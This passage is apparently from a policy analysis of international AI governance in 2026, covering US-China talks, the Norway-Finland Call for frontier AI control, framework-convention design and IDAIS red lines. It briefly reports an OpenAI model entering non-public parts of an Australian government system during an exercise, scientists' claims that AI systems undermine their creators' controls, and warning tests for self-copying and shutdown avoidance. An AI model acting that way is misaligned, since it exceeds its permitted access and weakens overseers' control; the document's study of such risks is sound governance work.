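On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech in New York. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Pre-release testing would be the most useful item for a later agreement, because a threshold needs shared testing methods. But these were American expectations, and EconoTimes'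 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found neither item in China's public summary.

The leaders met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the promise's scope in different ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved.

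The first version would affect much military software, including air defence systems that fire automatically at incoming missiles. The narrower version would probably require no change, since neither country is known to let a machine start a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima sentence. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour, one every 18 seconds, is involved in each decision but arguably does not control it. While Bessent was describing this understanding, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding protocol on autonomous weapons.

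China's account is broader than Bessent's in one way, but does not confirm it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This could cover civilian AI as well as weapons. But Xinhua presents it as Xi's call to both countries, not as an agreement between them. The article does report that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, but it does not mention military decisions.

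| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same, in almost identical words |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super intelligence" dialogue, next exchange by November; incident channel | AI dialogue, next exchange in November; incident channel |
| Before Shenzhen, November 2026 | Plan to share good practice on testing models before release and on human judgment | Neither item in the public summary |
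| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major military actions | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

There appears to be no joint text of the Shenzhen understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The courts that ruled on the Aegean communiqué and the Doha minutes had documents to interpret, but a lawyer interpreting the Shenzhen understanding would have only a finance minister's television interview and a news agency's summary.

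It is also unclear whether the two governments have held the AI dialogue again since September. Two days before the summit, they had not announced a separate date for the November exchange, and neither Bessent's interview nor Xinhua's account describes a separate exchange. The two presidents may have counted their own conversation as the exchange, but that would not settle who staffs the channel at night.

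Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. The main unfinished business is tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a tariff truce. The governments have not announced an AI agreement for Miami. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so anything new on AI is more likely to come from the two leaders' meeting than from the summit's declaration.

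### Is this the start of something?

The statements show some progress. In 2024 the two governments agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither planned to automate. By late 2026 they were also discussing conventional operations and had promised a standing channel. They kept the idea of human control after the American presidency changed, but did not continue the Geneva talks.

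The US-Soviet risk-reduction centres also began small, and opened 29 months after Reagan and Gorbachev's Geneva statement. At that pace, a working AI channel would open in February 2029. AI negotiators could probably move faster because they need far less new equipment, but the officials who set up the centres started with a detailed design from the Senate's working group.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing AI channel that draws on the two countries' 1998 maritime safety agreement. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. This advice is sensible, although the maritime agreement's record is discouraging.

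Chinese experts have suggested similarly limited steps. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends shared terminology, practice exercises and a way to report incidents. She also warns that the United States or China could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche makes the same point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and adds that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a notice or how to respond.

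The argument that these statements are substitutes starts from that gap. Leaders announced the channel in September and took credit for it, but by mid-November the public still did not know who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or how a government should respond to an alert. In the earlier calculation, the announcement has used up some political credit without yet making a treaty easier to reach. Officials may have settled more in private. If so, they could easily publish the criteria, which would make it harder for the next administration to let the channel lapse.

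Still, there is no sign that the statements displaced a treaty. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The more realistic danger is that both governments will treat announcing a channel as finishing the job.

New American chip restrictions are weaker evidence for either side. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the restrictions will test the fragile improvement in relations. But the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still reached agreements with it on hotlines and missile launches. Distrust gives rivals a reason to warn each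 other. China has often withdrawn from military contacts in response to American actions, so it is mildly encouraging that it went ahead with the meeting.

The link to trade could hurt the dialogue more. Although it gives the AI talks regular meetings and senior officials with access to both presidents, which the Geneva talks lacked, the AI talks could end if the tariff truce collapsed. Trade negotiators are also not the obvious people to judge a technical warning about a model.

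### What a warning about automated research would need

The channel is best suited to accidents that look like attacks. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese government system instead, both countries would have gained from a quick message saying that the intrusion was accidental and that the company had stopped it. Even this message would require a staffed office in each country and some reason for Beijing to believe it.

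A warning about research automation is harder. Suppose the two governments have adopted the automated share from the earlier invented clauses, with its 80 per cent threshold, and in June 2027 an American company calculates that its share has reached 83 per cent.

The US government needs a comparable figure before it can pass one to Beijing, and neither Anthropic's announcement to investors nor the risk summaries that companies send to California provides one. Congress or a regulator would have to require companies to report the share, perhaps within ten days of crossing the threshold, and China would need an equivalent rule for its own developers.

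The official on duty would then need permission to send the figure. Automation is not an incident in the ordinary sense, because nothing has gone wrong at the company, so the governments would have to list it separately as a reportable event and define it the same way in English and Chinese. They would also have to decide how much to reveal. An AI notice could be as approximate as the US and Soviet notices of submarine missile tests. It could give a range, such as 80 to 90 per cent, and leave out the company's name and methods.

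Someone in Beijing must be available to receive the notice and know what to do with it. The two sides might agree that the recipient will acknowledge it within 24 hours and that technical experts will speak within a week. Without such a routine, Chinese officials might wait for instructions from their leaders, as they seem to have done after the 2001 collision near Hainan. The experts would want to know how the company counted its research hours and whether anyone outside the company had checked the count. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, which would give these experts some practice.

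Even with all this in place, the American government would have a strong reason not to send the warning. Notice of a missile test reassures the other side that it is not under attack, but a rival notified of automated research would learn that it is falling behind. China might respond by pushing its own companies to go faster or by trying to steal the model. American officials would foresee this and be tempted to dispute the company's figure or wait another month.

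Regular reporting would reduce the problem. If both countries exchanged figures every quarter, Beijing might see 41, 55 and 70 per cent before it saw 83. The last figure would be less of a shock, and a missing report would attract attention. But quarterly figures would also show each side how far ahead or behind it was, so the leader might refuse to share them. The governments would probably have to agree on the exchange while neither was sure who would reach 80 per cent first.

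## A trigger in a political text: the September 2026 call and the idea of a framework convention

In the same week that Washington and Beijing announced their channel for AI incidents, about twenty other governments suggested an institution that would call states together once AI became capable enough. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published the suggestion on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly. Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister raised the idea of a framework convention on AI, a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves specific duties to later protocols. Nobody has yet agreed to write such a treaty, but it could include a trigger.

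### What the leaders asked for

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has fewer than 300 words before the signatures. The leaders ask companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore" setting up an international institution that could write standards, help to verify that they are kept, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

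At least one newspaper article, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), reported that the Call seeks "binding international government oversight". But the word "binding" does not appear in the Call, and the leaders asked states only to "explore" the institution. A Turkish account, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), correctly describes the text as non-binding. The word "mandatory" may have caused the confusion, but the leaders used it in a request to companies, which can make a test compulsory under their own protocols without any law.

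Stubb went a little further than the text. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), he encourages UN members to take steps to ensure that institutions with these powers exist. The other signatories accepted only the weaker wording. They "call for" action instead of committing to take it themselves, so it is hard to say what a government would have to do to break its word.

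| Part | What the Call contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | "Capability" | Which capability, and how to measure it |
| Threshold | A mention of thresholds | Where they lie |
| Arbiter | Perhaps the new institution | Who would decide that AI had crossed one |
| Consequence | The institution convenes states | What the states do when they meet |
| Legal force | None | Whether a treaty should follow |

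The Seoul ministers went further on measurement in 2024 by naming two dangerous capabilities. But neither they nor the governments at the other AI summits said what would happen after a threshold was crossed. The Call provides for a meeting in that case.

### Who signed, and what they did next

Reports give different numbers of signatories because the list grew and sources counted it differently. At the launch it had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. France joined on 23 September, and by 25 September Perspektif found 26 countries on Norway's list. The latest figure, about 30, comes from a Slovak report of 2 November, Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti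 AI* (2026). The United States and China are not on the list, and neither were Britain, Italy and Poland in late September.

Six of the governments met companies and researchers in Paris on 9 November and signed a declaration that cites the Call. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the six were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. This time the signatories wrote "we commit". They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository.

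That made the content somewhat firmer within seven weeks, on the part of the Call that burdens governments least. Three days later Norway signed another AI text, this time with Britain, on computing, defence and testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

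### What a duty to convene is worth

Even if the institution existed and had to call a meeting within a week of a threshold being crossed, governments might hear the evidence and take no action. European governments already have a similar duty to meet over unusual military activity, and it did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

A meeting could still help with governments that have not made up their minds. Without a duty to meet, somebody has to propose a meeting, and the country whose company crossed the threshold has a strong reason to wait. Other governments may not know that the threshold has been crossed. An automatic meeting takes the decision to meet away from the leading country and gives the others a deadline for deciding what they want.

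A duty to meet is easier to accept than a duty to stop, mainly because a mistaken meeting costs much less than a mistaken halt. Suppose that one finding in five is a false alarm, and that halting the largest training runs costs their owners $1 billion a day. A mistaken halt of thirty days would cost $30 billion, so governments would demand near-certainty before agreeing to one. A mistaken meeting would cost only travel and accommodation, so governments could set a lower threshold for meeting and accept rougher evidence. If the automated share of AI research rose from 41 to 55, 70 and then 83 per cent in successive quarters, a threshold of 50 per cent would trigger a meeting six months before the share passed 80.

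Six months is useful only if the governments have something to decide. If they start by arguing about what the numbers mean, they will probably finish with a statement of concern, and leaders will get credit for responding. They could lower this risk by agreeing beforehand on a draft decision and a voting rule, or on a small consequence that takes effect unless the meeting votes against it, such as monthly instead of quarterly reports.

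Governments can also already meet in the UN Security Council. France, which then presided over the Council, convened it on 23 September for what the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as its first meeting focused specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it spreads expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons. Nine of the Council's fifteen members can put a subject on the agenda, and the veto does not apply to that decision. The Council can also impose legal duties on every UN member, as it did in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, but the United States and China can veto such duties. Governments still lack the measurement that would trigger a meeting and a rule requiring one.

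### Framework conventions: ozone and climate

Singapore suggested a framework convention more tentatively than the headline implied. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told the General Assembly on 26 September that governments should rule nothing out, and gave a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" as one possibility. He thought it was too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. Garekar reports that he also wanted an institution to do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear technology and the International Telecommunication Union does for networks.

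The best precedent for this design is the Vienna Convention of March 1985 on protecting the ozone layer. Governments promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but did not have to cut any chemical. The United States, Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden had pressed for limits on the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals suspected of destroying ozone, while the European Community preferred a cap on the capacity to make them. Neither side gave way, so the convention included neither measure. But the delegates also passed a resolution to restart talks on a CFC protocol, with the aim of finishing them in 1987.

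They met that date with the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, in which governments agreed to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The convention had kept the negotiators together and given them a deadline. But British scientists had also reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after the Vienna signing, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits, so it is hard to know how much the convention added. At least it did not replace the protocol, even though governments had settled for it because they could not agree on cuts.

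Governments used the same design for the climate in 1992 and moved much more slowly.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention adopted | March 1985 | May 1992 |
| First protocol with binding cuts | Montreal, September 1987 | Kyoto, December 1997 |
| Protocol took effect | January 1989 | February 2005 |
| Required cut | Half of CFC consumption | About 5 per cent of industrial countries' emissions, on average |
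| United States | Ratified the protocol | Signed but never ratified |

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest expected to sell the substitutes, whereas greenhouse gases come from nearly all economic activity. The United States led the push for ozone cuts, but in 1997 its Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that bound rich countries without also setting commitments for developing ones. Climate negotiators also never agreed on a voting rule for their main decisions, so they have worked by consensus.

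AI resembles ozone in that only a handful of companies train frontier models. In most other respects it is closer to climate, or even harder to regulate. No company has a substitute to sell in place of a more capable model, and the two leading countries regard AI as a source of military power.

### Where the trigger would go

Drafters of an AI framework convention could split the trigger between the convention and a protocol. The convention would contain the less burdensome parts: the method of measuring automated research, regular reporting, the body that judges the figures, and a duty to meet when a low threshold is crossed. The protocol would contain the duty to halt when a higher threshold is crossed. The convention would then itself be a triggered agreement with a mild consequence, and governments that rejected the protocol would still take part in the measuring.

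The thresholds need a way to change as the technology does, and the Montreal Protocol offers a good model. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. The members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the timetable for chemicals already under control, and the decision binds all of them without another round of ratification. They moved the end of CFC production in rich countries to 2000, and then to 1996. An AI protocol could let members revise its thresholds in the same way, though a government that expects to be outvoted may refuse to join.

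Timing is the main weakness of a framework convention. If governments sign it and leave the protocol until AI systems approach the threshold, they will be too late. The Montreal Protocol took more than fifteen months to enter into force after it was negotiated, which was fast for a treaty. Seven weeks after the Call, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Negotiators would have to write the halt protocol alongside the convention, and governments would have to ratify it before the threshold is reached.

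### The objections from Washington and Beijing

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He wanted to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Kratsios, his science adviser, warned the Security Council the next day about a drift towards global governance.

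The administration has given several reasons for its refusal. In New Delhi in February, Kratsios complained about "bureaucracies and centralised control", as quoted in SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In its AI Action Plan, as summarised in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, the administration objects to burdensome rules, "cultural agendas that do not align with American values" and growing Chinese influence over international bodies. It would rather set standards by getting other countries to use American technology. But in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg is sceptical of supranational bodies but open to working with other governments on some security threats.

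The complaint about bureaucracy fits a licensing agency better than a body whose main power is to call a meeting. Kratsios's point about drift is harder to dismiss. He makes the stepping-stone argument as an opponent, and the ozone case supports him, because governments went from a convention with almost no obligations to binding cuts in thirty months. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to win Washington over by starting small, because if American officials expect a modest first step to lead to a large one, they will resist the first step too.

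China, by contrast, favours international institutions for AI but wants to help design them. In July 2025 its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, that would emphasise giving developing countries access to the technology. Beijing may therefore see the institution in the Call as a competitor, much as it may have seen Europe's code of conduct for space as a rival to its own treaty.

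Some critics think the Call is too weak. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomes such appeals but wants every country to license AI systems, shut non-compliant companies out of its market and halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubts that a single agency could handle such varied problems and would update existing UN bodies instead. The Call is compatible with that view, since the leaders asked states to build on existing mechanisms.

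### Starting without the two leading powers

Countries without a dangerous technology have started a treaty on it before. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed in 1958 that the United Nations act against their spread, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union later took over the drafting, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, though China and France did not join until 1992. But the treaty mainly restricted countries that did not yet have the weapons, which suited those that did. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

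A duty to halt AI training looks more like the 2017 treaty, because it would fall on the countries leading in AI. Requiring countries to measure, report and meet is less one-sided, and a coalition could plausibly set up such a duty and leave room for the United States and China to join.

The coalition would need some way to draw them in. The Montreal Protocol's members stopped importing CFCs from countries outside it and created a fund to help poorer members pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The signatories of the Call have some comparable leverage. Many are large markets for AI, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. They are unlikely to use this leverage against the United States, on which many of them depend for defence. An offer would probably work better, such as one set of tests that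 a company could pass once and rely on in thirty countries. American companies have already shown some interest by signing in Paris.

The coalition could also decide when the halt protocol takes effect. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from countries with two thirds of world consumption, so no small group could be bound alone. Suppose the United States had 70 per cent of the computing power used for the largest training runs, China 20 and everyone else 10. If the halt protocol required ratification by countries with 85 per cent, it could not take effect without both powers, and neither would have to stop while the other carried on. The convention could begin its measurements and meetings with far fewer members.

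Somebody would still have to present the text to the two governments without making it look like a finished European draft. The Call began among friends. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes Støre recruiting Canada's prime minister by text message and getting a yes within ten minutes. Britain may be better placed to do this, even though it was not among the early signatories. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the Call that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

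## Agreement among scientists: dialogue communiqués and red lines

Scientists from the United States, China and several other countries proposed a trigger for AI almost three years before the leaders' Call of September 2026. On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, nineteen scientists and policy experts agreed on the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They recommended "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system" (IDAIS, 2023). In this debate, a red line is something an AI system must never do or be able to do.

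No government has signed anything so drastic. Scientists can, because they sign only for themselves and the duties they recommend would mostly fall on others. They can also keep meeting when official relations break down. Three of the dialogues took place while American and Chinese officials went more than two years without talks on AI. And if a dispute depends on a fact, such as whether a test can detect some capability, scientists may be able to settle it. But they cannot promise anything on a government's behalf, so their statements are not even political commitments.

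### From Ditchley to London

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from AI companies, according to IDAIS.

The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its signatories said that no AI system should seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. They also said that no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators about these dangers. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries whose rules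 failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

The first line on the list matters most for research automation. It rules out any model that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", including by building new systems at least as capable as itself. Suppose a company's models design, code and train their successor while a manager signs off on each training run. The manager has approved the work but hardly assisted with it. On a strict reading, the models have crossed the line because they can do the work without help. The company would surely argue that the manager's approval is enough. The scientists also did not say how much improvement counts, so it is unclear whether a model that fixes one bug in its own training code would cross the line.

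In Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to what governments should prepare, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. First, under emergency preparedness agreements, national safety authorities would meet in an international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and writing contingency plans. Second, developers would have to make a convincing safety case before deploying any model above a given threshold. Third, governments and philanthropists would fund research on verification, so that states could check what developers, and eventually other states, claim about their models and training runs.

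The Venice statement also separates the red line from an early-warning threshold below it. If the red line is a model that can copy itself onto outside computers unaided, evaluators could test separately whether a model can get money, rent a server, move its files and avoid shutdown. A model that managed three of the four would set off the warning, and states could then require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. Futurism found the statement relatively vague about the risks and how they might arise. The Beijing list partly addresses that complaint, but neither text gives figures for its thresholds.

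The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 was about deception by AI systems. Its signatories said that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls, and called for red lines that an international body could help verify.

In London in April 2026, the scientists concentrated on cyberattacks and biological weapons. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capability that "trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release", through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" (English text in Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤*, 2026). This is the closest the scientists have come to a triggered agreement. They specified what to measure and what should happen when a threshold is crossed, and their compact would be legally binding, but they gave no figure for the threshold and did not name anyone to judge whether it had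 been crossed. They also did not say whether the compact would be a treaty or an arrangement between each government and its own companies, and they mentioned loss of control only as a more distant danger.

### Who signed

The signature lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* include people with government ties as well as scientists. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed at Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. So did Xue Lan. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to China's State Council. Two signatories at Shanghai worked for a research institute under China's industry ministry. A serving Singaporean official and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed at Venice. No serving US federal official appears on the first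 four lists.

The dialogues therefore had better access to the Chinese government than to the US government. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the IDAIS organisers. Their account does not name the officials.

Critics can fairly object that the signatories selected themselves. Seven people signed all of the first four statements, and scientists who think the danger is exaggerated had little reason to attend. The statements show that well-informed people in both countries share a worry, but they don't show how common that worry is in their field.

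The signatories' independence is also in question. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national objectives. A Chinese professor's signature may therefore reveal less about private belief than an American's, but more about what the government will tolerate, which is useful to a diplomat. Some signatories on both sides also have ties to AI developers. An Anthropic researcher signed at Venice and Shanghai, and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed at Beijing.

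### A research agenda and a deadline

In April 2025, Singapore's government brought together a wider group to consider an easier question, which safety research should come first. The result was the Singapore Consensus. The second edition, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The organisers reasoned that rivals can share some safety work without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety.

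The contributors left policy out, which made agreement easier. But their 2026 priorities include "metrics for AI R&D automation" and ways for outside authorities to learn when a model in internal use crosses a regulatory threshold. A triggered agreement would need both. The priorities also include "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control, so leading scientists still considered this work unfinished more than two years after Beijing.

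Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

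The campaign offers examples of red lines but does not endorse any particular one. One example, which the organisers credit to Chinese and American scientists, is a ban on systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording omits the Beijing requirement of human assistance, so the manager's signature would now clearly be enough.

Participants in follow-up workshops have agreed more on areas of risk than on specific red lines. The campaign reports that the same six areas came up independently at each workshop, although the workshops had the same organisers. The organisers caution in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) that the specific red lines participants discussed "do not represent full consensus".

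The organisers had hoped governments would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit, refine them at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and open treaty negotiations by December. The New Delhi declaration contained no red lines. At Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, IISD reports. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for them again in September (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

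With less than four weeks of the year left, governments have no such agreement. On 24 November, Guterres was still asking the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives a new target of late 2027. The leaders' Call of September comes closest to a result, but it does not prohibit anything.

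### How experts helped to get half a test ban

Scientists have helped rival governments move towards a treaty before. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. They included Americans, Soviets and one Chinese physicist. Like the AI dialogues, the Pugwash conferences that followed were private, and many participants also advised their governments.

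The next summer, governments tried a different kind of meeting, the Geneva Conference of Experts, which ran from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Four Western and four Eastern countries each chose their own delegation. They asked the experts whether a monitoring system could detect violations of a nuclear test ban, but not whether there should be a ban.

In seven weeks, the scientists agreed on which signals to use to detect nuclear explosions, including sound waves, radioactive debris and tremors in the ground, and designed a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They concluded that the network would have a good chance of identifying explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban, and talks opened that October.

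But an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The experts expected 20 to 100 tremors a year above the 5-kiloton level that the network could not identify. They accepted that inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, but left governments to decide how many visits to allow and who would control them.

The 5-kiloton figure rested largely on a single American underground test. New tests in October 1958 gave weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so the network would perform as promised only above roughly 20 kilotons. When the United States presented these data in January 1959, the Soviet delegates refused to reopen the report. American physicists then calculated that a large cavern could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton test might look like a 1-kiloton test. Experts from both sides met again late that year and ended with separate, conflicting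 statements.

The threshold had become a political issue because it affected how many foreign inspectors would enter Soviet territory. If inspectors visited one in five unidentified tremors, they would make 20 visits in a year with 100 such tremors and 60 in a year with 300. Each side had a reason to prefer its own seismologists' findings, since the United States feared undetected tests and the Soviet Union feared spying.

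At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", that would record tremors without foreign staff. That December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven. In August 1963 the two governments and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground, which made inspectors unnecessary. Both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

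Public alarm about fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis probably did more than the scientists to produce the treaty. But the scientists had shown governments which tests they could detect without inspectors, and the treaty banned roughly those tests.

The AI dialogues resemble Pugwash. The American and Chinese governments have not yet held anything like the Geneva conference, where experts they chose would have to answer questions such as whether inspectors could measure the automated share of AI research to within ten percentage points. The figure would probably need revising within months, so the two governments should agree on how to revise it before they know whom a revision would favour. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the scholar Dong thinks that scientists can decide what to test and what evidence to require, but that it is naive to expect verification to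 remove politics completely.

### Traces in official texts

Some of the communiqués' wording turns up in later official texts, as would be expected if they are influencing governments, though the evidence of a link varies.

| Scientists' wording | Later text | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing: "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Seoul ministers, May 2024: "without explicit human approval or permission" | Close wording, ten weeks apart |
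| Venice: "scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and "early-warning thresholds" | China's AI safety association, February 2025: "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and "early warning thresholds" | Nearly the same wording, and some of the same people |
| Venice: a body to convene authorities, set standards and use verification | Leaders' Call, September 2026: an institution to do much the same for states | Similar design only |
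| Beijing: no self-improvement without approval | Chinese standards committee, September 2026: concern about "recursive self-improvement" | Shared subject only |

The similarity between the scientists' wording and the Seoul ministers' statement may come from technical work that both groups drew on, rather than from the scientists' influence. People who test AI models were already using the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", which the ministers adopted. The ministers also wrote "adaptation" where the scientists had written "improve", which moved the text away from research automation.

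Only the second match amounts to documented influence. The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Yao, Xue and Fu, who had all signed at Venice, helped build it. Another passage in the document it shared at its launch, about curbing "dangerous models", closely follows the Beijing statement. Singer and colleagues reproduce the document.

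Even so, the association's exact relationship to the government is unclear, and it had no apparent role in testing Chinese models when Singer and colleagues wrote. They suspect that the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. The wording also differs by language, with a commitment to early warning "thresholds" in the English version but only to giving early warning in the Chinese.

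The Chinese standards committee's concern could have come from elsewhere. Zheng Nanning, an expert who briefed China's top leadership on AI in April 2025, publicly warned in July of that year about losing control through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Zheng is not on any of the first four signature lists.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi saying in July 2026 that AI must be "always under human control". The phrase resembles the dialogues' language but is older. An advisory committee to China's science ministry used it in ethical norms published in 2021, two years before the Ditchley meeting. Xue Lan, a future signatory, chaired the committee and so may have helped to put the phrase into official use.

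## Who would declare the trigger: scientific bodies as arbiters

Under a triggered agreement, someone would have to announce that a particular company had crossed a red line, which scientists who only propose red lines do not have to do. The announcement could oblige governments to stop training runs that cost billions of dollars. Two international scientific bodies that already assess AI are the obvious candidates for arbiter, although governments designed neither of them for the job.

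### What an arbiter needs

The arbiter would need a mandate to establish a particular fact, such as whether any company has automated more than 80 per cent of its research. Scientists asked to review the evidence on AI in general can write a good 300-page report without answering that question.

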